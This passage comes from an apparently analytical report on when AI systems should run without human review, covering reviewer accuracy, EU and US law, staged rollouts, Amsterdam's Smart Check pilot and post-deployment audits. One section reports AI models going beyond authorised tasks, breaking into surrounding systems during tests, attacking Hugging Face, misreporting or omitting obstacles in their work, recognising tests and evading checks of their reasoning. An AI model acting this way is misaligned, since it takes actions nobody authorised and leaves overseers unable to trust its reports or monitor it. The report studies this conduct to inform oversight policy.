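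| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's rules and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

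Reviewers with more information refused more actions, both safe and unsafe, but they were also better at telling the two apart. Signal detection can separate this skill from caution by measuring the distance between the bell curves for safe and unsafe actions. That distance rose from about 1.3 standard deviations with the short description to about 1.8 with the organised screen.

Most of the gain came from having the facts at all. Organising them may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the log and the same number with the organised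 screen.

The catch rates would probably be much lower in ordinary work, because half of the proposals in the study were unsafe. If only 4% had been unsafe, and the volunteers had tried to make as few mistakes as possible, the signal-detection formula would give a catch rate of about 3% with the short description and 18% with the organised screen. These are rough figures from a simple model, but they are closer to what happened in the Claude Code experiment, where each tester met a single dangerous command.

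Explanations from the AI help reviewers less than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference to how well the human and AI performed together. Amin and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance.

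An organisation can also ask for review less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because reviewers tire, a policy that sends them more cases can be less safe than one that sends fewer. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, one of them dangerous, and asks the user to approve each one. At the Claude Code rates, where users stop 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the chance of stopping the dangerous action is about 7%. If software instead picks out five suspicious actions and asks only about those, includes the dangerous one 70% of the time, and the user still stops 17%, the chance rises to about 12%. Asking less often is safer in this example as long as the software selects the dangerous action at least 41% of the time. The gain would be larger if people read five prompts more carefully than the first few of 300, but that also needs measuring.

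Finally, the person and the AI can do different parts of a task instead of both giving a complete answer. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance. On average, the human-AI combinations in these experiments did better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.22), but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show that dividing the work helped.

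## When the law requires human review

The law sometimes forbids an organisation to run an AI system without human review, even if the organisation's tests show that review makes results worse. In the worked example, an organisation that had to keep reviewers who caught only 15% of errors would pay an extra $5.40 per case, so it matters whether review has benefits besides catching errors. Other rules let the organisation choose but require tests before anyone uses the system.

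### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of an online credit application refused automatically and online recruitment without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody complains.

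The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, also require the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. This condition would apply to a service like Utah's prescription renewals.

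Article 22 doesn't always require human review before a decision takes effect. Where an exception applies, the system may run alone as long as people can get a human to reconsider the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

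The Court of Justice disagreed. A German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores, and the Court of Justice concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ could not have obtained from either company the explanation that the GDPR provides for. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have been the decision-maker, and the bank generally would not have known how the score came about.

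SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because that law regulated how companies use scores but not how they produce them.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. If a bank's staff often lent to people with low scores after looking at their income and savings, the same score might not count as a decision. The judgment doesn't set a percentage for how often lenders must follow a score before it counts as one. The case concerned two separate companies, but the court's reasoning suggests that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever its own software recommends.

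An organisation can check whether its human review meets the legal requirement by counting how often staff depart from the system's recommendation, although the count means little without the system's error rate. It can also check whether staff look at evidence the system did not use and whether they have the authority to overrule it.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. These were still under negotiation when the amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

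### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. Article 14 covers human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

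- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button

This list doesn't require a person to approve each output. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so for some systems a person who watches and can intervene may be enough. In this report, such a system still counts as running alone.

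The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it may appear. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instruction do little to remove it.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

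A second person's check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. Article 14 also lets EU or national lawmakers drop the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also cope as well as possible with faults and resist attacks, including inputs designed to make it err. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs.

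The article sets no minimum figure for accuracy, so somebody still has to choose a standard. The stated accuracy comes from the provider's tests. A hospital that relied on it without testing the system locally could find the system less accurate than expected, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

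| Systems | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the EU's main general limit on letting a system decide alone.

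### Federal agencies in the United States

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, issued a rule for them that concentrates on testing. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. An AI use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

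Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the agency can't see the vendor's code, it can query the system and study the answers. The agency must also assess the effects of using the system and of not using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews that assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

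Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. An agency that doesn't follow these practices must safely stop using the system. Small, short pilots can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work.

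OMB allows AI to act without human approval in some cases, and gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, whereas a person in the EU can complain to a regulator and go to court, as OQ did.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on 90 high-impact uses, four of which it had retired or returned to pre-deployment. NASA had not completed the independent review of its only high-impact system, and the State Department's inventory described no appeal process for its two high-impact systems.

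The rules still applied in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explained how they cover hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that using software to summarise applicants' documents is not high-impact if the official reads the underlying record and bases the decision on it, but is high-impact if the official simply approves the software's output. OPM's test is similar to the Court of Justice's, since both consider how much the final decision actually depends on the machine.

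Under OPM's approach, an agency that classes its officials' review as independent no longer has to follow OMB's minimum practices for that use. But an official who reads a summary first may be influenced by it when reading the record, so the agency could wrongly class the review as independent and skip tests in the cases where they would have helped.

### State rules on insurance and dismissal

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer denies a claim or a request for treatment as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including an AI system.

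The rule covers denials but not approvals, so an insurer can still let software approve treatment without human review. Reviewers therefore spend their time on decisions where an error would hurt the patient. An insurer that also wanted to catch mistaken approvals could audit a sample.

California's legislature has sought similar protection for workers. Its first attempt, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relied mainly on such a system would have needed a person to review its output together with other relevant information, such as a manager's evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and lawmakers returned to the idea in 2026.

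Requiring managers to gather other evidence protects workers better than banning decisions made solely by AI, because a manager may satisfy the ban just by clicking "approve" on a list of dismissals. Gathering evidence makes the manager more likely to discover, for example, that a worker's output fell because of a broken machine.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that they share two flaws. People can't reliably do the checking the policies expect. And because the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the output instead of on the agency that chose the system or the company that sold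 it.

His first claim has good support where people review a stream of routine outputs. In the Claude Code experiment, for example, testers stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. The claim has less support where reviewers have time, different evidence and few cases. His second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected if human oversight had not been available. But OPM's guidance shows how oversight could help such a system get accepted, since having a reviewer can remove the duty to test it.

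Green proposes requiring an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The proposal is demanding but practical for large programmes. A test with planted errors can require thousands of cases, which a small town might take years to see, but the town could share results with others that use the same system under the same working conditions. But if caseworkers often make mistakes without the software, a long wait for proof harms the people affected by those mistakes.

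Regulators also have to decide how to test compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but not that anyone presses the button in time. Green's argument is a strong reason to use experiments, at least for the systems that could do the most harm.

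### What review can do besides catching errors

One reply to Green is that the law can require better reviewers. Stakeholders quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say that oversight depends on people with enough "AI literacy, training and authority". Article 14 sets similar conditions for checking biometric matches, but it does not limit how many cases a person may review in an hour, so an employer can give a qualified reviewer only 90 seconds per case. A legal duty to measure reviewers' performance would expose this problem.

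The other reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Even if it corrects few errors, review may make someone answerable for the decision, help explain it, provide a way to appeal or show respect for the person affected. These are good reasons for human involvement, but they don't all require it before the decision takes effect.

**Accountability.** Unlike a program, a named official can answer questions from a court or a newspaper. But the official who approved the use of the system can do this as well as the clerk who approved one output, and had more power to prevent the harm. OMB's requirement that somebody sign to accept the risk places responsibility with that official before the system handles its first case. Holding a clerk responsible for errors she had no realistic chance of noticing would misplace blame in the way Green describes.

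OQ needed to know which facts had lowered her score. A bank clerk who had seen only the score could not have told her, however carefully he considered her application. To explain a decision, a person needs access to the system's reasons, and can give them to the applicant afterwards if she still has time to challenge the decision.

An appeal comes after a decision and draws on the knowledge of the person affected, which advance review often lacks. An applicant can point out that the system has confused her with a neighbour of the same name, an error that a reviewer would not see from the file alone.

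**Respect.** Some people believe that nobody should lose a job or a home unless another person has considered their case. This is the strongest of the four reasons for reviewing decisions before they take effect, because a later apology doesn't change how the person was treated. It is convincing only if the reviewer actually considers the case. For a small matter, such as a parking permit, many people would probably prefer a quick automated answer, and the GDPR's exception for explicit consent lets them choose it.

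### Before the decision or afterwards

Whether advance review or later reconsideration corrects more errors depends partly on who appeals. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. If staff review every refusal in advance and catch 60% of the errors, they correct 60. If they review only on request, perhaps 30 of the wrongly refused applicants and 45 of the others will ask. With the applicants' own evidence, staff might correct 80% of the errors they see, or 24.

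| Illustrative case | Reviews | Errors corrected | People still wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every refusal in advance | 1,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Review on request afterwards | 75 | 24 | 76 |

Review on request corrects about one error for every three reviews, compared with one for every 17 in advance review. But it leaves nearly twice as many people wrongly refused, because most of them never ask for a review. To correct as many errors as advance review, the office would need 75 of the 100 people wrongly refused to appeal. People who are ill, who don't read the language well or who don't know that a machine decided their case are the least likely to appeal. An office can get more people to appeal by explaining each refusal and letting them challenge it by phone.

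Appeals also reveal only one kind of mistake. Someone who receives a benefit by mistake has little reason to appeal, so the office needs audits to find those errors.

Reconsidering a decision helps little after the harm is done. A bank that refuses a loan today can grant it next week, with some inconvenience to the customer, but a patient wrongly denied urgent treatment may die before winning an appeal. Arizona's rule is easiest to defend in such cases because the medical director reviews the file before the denial takes effect. Advance review matters much less for a system like IDx-DR, whose mistaken referrals lead only to an eye examination.

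When a decision is urgent and a mistake would be harmful, an organisation can sometimes let the AI system take a temporary step and leave the final decision to a person. For example, a bank's software might freeze a suspicious payment at once and have an employee decide within the hour whether to release it. The bank can then stop a theft without waiting for an employee, and the customer gets a human decision before losing anything permanently.

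## Trial use, refusal and withdrawal

An organisation can change its decision over time. It can let a system do more in steps, as Utah does with prescription renewals, and learn from real cases before mistakes can do much harm. This protects people only if someone is prepared to stop the system or return to an earlier step when the results are poor.

### Five steps towards running alone

| Step | New evidence | Reason to go on | Reason to go back |
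|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow mode:** outputs have no effect | Errors and unusable inputs among current local cases | Results meet the written standard, overall and for each group | Results miss the standard |
| **Limited pilot:** a few sites use the system, and people review every output | How staff and the public respond, and how many errors reviewers catch | Outcomes are at least as good as at similar sites without it | Outcomes are worse, or someone comes to serious harm |
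| **Review of every case:** all sites use the system | Reviewers' catch rate at full workload, and rarer errors | The upper bound on the error rate is below the limit for running alone | Queues grow, or reviewers catch too few errors |
| **Review of a sample:** people check a random share of outputs in advance, and the rest take effect directly | Whether results hold when most outputs go unchecked | The error rate stays below the limit for a period fixed in advance | The sample shows too many errors |
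| **Running alone:** people only audit outputs afterwards | Slow changes, and faults that arrive with updates | None, as this is the last step | An audit finds too many errors, or the software changes |

In shadow mode, staff shouldn't see the system's outputs while they decide the same cases, or their answers can't serve as a comparison. An expert who doesn't know which answer came from the system should settle disagreements. The expert should also check some cases where the system and the staff agree, since both can be wrong.

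Shadow mode can't show how people react to outputs. In the Thai eye clinics, it would have revealed how many photographs the system rejected, but not how long nurses spent retaking them. A pilot can show this if some similar sites stay on the old method. If every site switches at once, the organisation can compare the results only with earlier ones, and the cases may have changed since then.

Having people review every case isn't always a safe step between shadow mode and letting the system run alone. In the worked example on costs, the total cost was higher with reviewers who caught only 15% of errors than with the system running alone. An organisation whose reviewers miss this many errors should improve the review before relying on it, or skip it and keep the system in shadow mode for longer.

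The organisation should write down the conditions for reducing review and for restoring it before each step begins. In the worked example, running alone was cheapest below an error rate of about 2.8%, so moving from full review to sampling could require an upper bound on the error rate below that figure. Restoring full review should take much less evidence. A single serious injury proves little about the error rate, but it can justify a pause while the organisation looks for the cause.

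### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports studied it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, after the city released the model's code and documents. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers.

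The model could not reject an application, but an investigation is a burden in itself. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which explicitly gave gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The city had trained it on past investigations, where more than half of the applications were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The labels also depended on caseworkers' judgement, so the model could learn any prejudice in their old decisions.

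The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, so this was a form of shadow mode. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

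These comparisons use wrongful flags as a share of everyone in a group. The city chose that measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. Other measures of the same model give a different picture:

| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
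| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the city's measure, in the second row, but Dutch applicants fare worse in the third, and correcting one gap can widen the other. If the city had removed four wrongful flags per 100 non-Dutch applicants and changed nothing else, both groups would have had the same figure in the second row, 13.7%. But 49 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants would still have been flagged, and only 28% of those flags would have been wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants.

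No one can calculate which measure is right, which is a good reason to ask the people affected. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a citizen council on work, participation and income advised the city on the model's design and use.

To correct the bias, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the city's measure, but the gap in the share of their flags that were wrong grew substantially. Among applicants who needed no investigation, the gap between full-time parents and others, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew substantially.

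### The pilot and the decision to stop

From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened every incoming application. (The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register on Overheid.nl gives the dates as April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the likelihood of finding an application that warranted one barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

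The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it could have been. Smart Check replaced their screening completely during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on the city to run its tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

The case for stopping is that the pilot missed the city's aims. More people faced investigation, the model found problems no more reliably than caseworkers had, and it still treated groups unequally. An earlier correction had seemed to work until it was applied to new applicants, so the city had little reason to trust another one quickly.

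One argument against the decision is that much of the trouble came from a threshold that was too low, which Lighthouse Reports considers easy to fix. If caseworkers had investigated 100 people and found 50 applications that warranted investigation, a model that led to 130 investigations with the same success rate would have found 65. A higher threshold might then have met the city's first aim. Refusing the model also returned applicants to a process with a similar fault, because caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men.

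The city was right to end live use, because raising the threshold would not have explained why the bias had reversed. But instead of shelving the model, the city could have returned it to shadow mode and tested a higher threshold on new applications while caseworkers made the decisions. Testing it this way before the pilot might have revealed the reversed bias before any applicant was investigated because of it.

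### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can withhold a model before customers have to decide how to use it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

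NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The two findings may be connected, since an agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle has more opportunities to go around a restriction.

OpenAI had made a different choice about GPT-6 Astra four weeks earlier. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

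OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release and strengthened its safeguards before releasing it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received it first and that ordinary subscribers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber abilities. For everyone else, the model and its filters refused risky requests, and a separate monitor could stop a task that looked unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledged that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

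Restricting access works best when the danger comes mainly from what some users would do with the model. OpenAI, for example, can give a security team an ability that it withholds from strangers. But an agent that exceeds its instructions can do so for any user, including a careful one with a harmless request. Limiting access to trusted customers doesn't fix that, although a monitor may catch some of the effects.

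OpenAI also had encouraging results when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its permitted scope. It based the test on the incident in which its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gave models very difficult or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. (OpenAI gives the first figure as 48% in its launch announcement.) The true rate could still be above zero when a model makes no attempts. After 100 such tests, for example, the upper bound would be 3%.

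### What outsiders can check

The cyber threshold is public, although words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement. OpenAI also published test results for GPT-6 Astra and named the abilities it was restricting, so outside experts can debate whether the restrictions fit the risk.

Much less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. These press accounts give neither the scores nor the pass mark, so an outsider can't tell from them how badly the model failed or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results. Giving up a launch on the eve of its developer conference does suggest that OpenAI gave the tests some weight.

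OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. The week before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI had said it would pause some training of its most capable models, according to Free Press Journal. It resumed that training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

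Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI set stricter default limits on cybersecurity help in its new models, and accepts that the limits make these models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

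The evidence on the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 is mixed. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The new models' omissions may be less serious, or OpenAI may have judged them more leniently. Outsiders can't tell which without GPT-6.1's scores.

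GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading checks of its written reasoning. thezvi therefore argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, but equal scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is more likely to detect that it is being tested.

### Auditing after people stop checking each case

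While people review every output, their corrections form a record of the system's errors, which ends when the review stops. If a system decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 1% wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of errors will log 60 a month. If it then runs alone and only 5% of errors lead to a complaint, the log will contain only five a month. A manager might mistake this drop for a large improvement, although the system is making as many mistakes as before.

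Complaints can reveal particular faults but not the error rate, so the organisation has to keep auditing a random sample of the system's decisions. The sample must include cases the system decided with high confidence, and auditors should reach their own answer before they see the system's.

How many cases must the organisation audit to notice the error rate rising from 1% to 2%? A simple method is to audit a fixed number and raise an alarm if the errors reach a certain count. In this table, each alarm level keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less:

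| Cases audited | Alarm if errors reach | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 1% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 500 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 85% |

In 1,000 cases, the organisation should expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one, so an alarm set at 16 errors distinguishes the two rates fairly well. In 250 cases, it should expect 2.5 and 5, and chance can easily hide the difference. If auditors notice only 60% of errors, the organisation needs about two-thirds more cases to have the same chance of detecting the change.

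The number of audited cases matters much more than their share of the total. A service that handles 2,000 cases a month and audits 5% of them takes ten months to reach 1,000 audits. In that time, the higher error rate would cause 200 extra errors, which would cost $100,000 in the worked example. Auditing 1,000 cases every month would cost $6,000 a month instead of $600, but would probably reveal the problem after about 20 extra errors. Whether the extra audits are worth the money depends on how likely the error rate is to rise, so it makes sense to audit more after a change in the software, staff or cases.

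Frequent audits also produce false alarms. A service that audits 1,000 cases every month has about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the error rate never changes. A first alarm should therefore lead to another sample or a temporary return to human review, unless the errors are serious enough to justify stopping at once.

Random audits are poor at finding rare, dangerous errors. If one case in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The organisation needs other ways to find them, such as incident reports and extra audits of the most dangerous types of case. It can also watch for changes it can detect without knowing the correct answers, such as a sudden rise in rejected photographs. These signals may appear on the day something changes, but they don't show how many outputs are wrong.

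### When an update makes old evidence unreliable

An update can suddenly change how a system behaves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI model for reading mammograms, on the same 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. Each version scored every examination from 1 to 10, where 10 meant a high risk of cancer.

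| Examinations with the top score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |
| All examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The newer version was better at identifying the cancers that radiologists had found, but the totals don't show that some cancers lost the top score. Of the cancers radiologists had found, 58 gained the top score and 11 lost it. In three of the 11, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total barely changed.

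In a programme like MASAI, where two radiologists read scans scored 10 and one reads the rest, the update would change which women get a second reader, and about 5% more scans would need one. The higher share of healthy women with the top score could also lead to more needless recalls if radiologists give weight to the score. The study can't show whether that would happen, because the radiologists had made their decisions years earlier in ordinary screening. The images also came from only two centres, which used the same type of machine.

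An organisation that had measured version 1.7 would therefore have the wrong error rate for version 2.1, even though the update was an improvement. Its threshold for human review and its estimate of reviewers' workload might also be wrong. Before it accepts an update, it should run both versions on held-out local cases and examine every case where the result changes. Cases audited since the system began to run alone are a good source, because auditors have already established the right answers.

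A new version of the system should go through a short period of shadow mode or full review before it runs alone. This is possible only if the supplier gives notice of updates and keeps the old version available for a while. The organisation can require both in its contract.

### Pressures on the decision

An organisation may not stop even when the result is clear. Amsterdam had put "a vast amount of time and money" into Smart Check, according to the Pulitzer Center. Money already spent shouldn't count in the decision, because no option can recover it. If a system has cost $2 million to build and each case now costs $5 more with it than without it, each use adds to the loss. Managers who promised savings may still find it easier to ask for another correction than to admit that the project failed.

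Fear of embarrassment can instead lead officials to abandon a model. The Rainforest Journalism Fund notes that biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system. Officials who remembered this had a strong reason to abandon a model that showed any bias, even if caseworkers were biased too.

Competition puts pressure on companies to release models quickly. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. But a company in that position risks losing customers and investors if it waits, while other people may bear much of the harm if it releases a model too early. Publishing the pass mark before testing would make the standard harder to adjust under that pressure.

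Staff cuts can make it impossible to return to human work. An office with 20 caseworkers who each decide 50 cases a month might introduce an AI system and keep only five of them. If a fault later forces the office to switch the system off, the five can decide only 250 of the 1,000 cases that arrive each month. Hiring and training replacements takes perhaps six months, and by then 4,500 cases are waiting. Such an office would find it hard to obey a legal duty to stop a faulty system, like the one US federal agencies have.

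The cuts also change the cost comparison. In the worked example, having people do the work became the cheapest option once the model's error rate passed about 10.9%. If the office has to hire temporary staff and its labour cost rises from $15 to $40 per case, that threshold rises to about 23.5%. The office might then keep a model that is wrong in more than a fifth of cases because it no longer employs the people who could do the work for $15 per case.

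An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping enough trained staff to handle urgent cases and having them decide some ordinary cases without the system each month. This keeps their skills in use and lets the organisation compare their current decisions with the model's. The organisation should count their pay as part of the cost of letting the system run alone. It can also give the power to stop the system to someone whose budget and reputation don't depend on keeping it.
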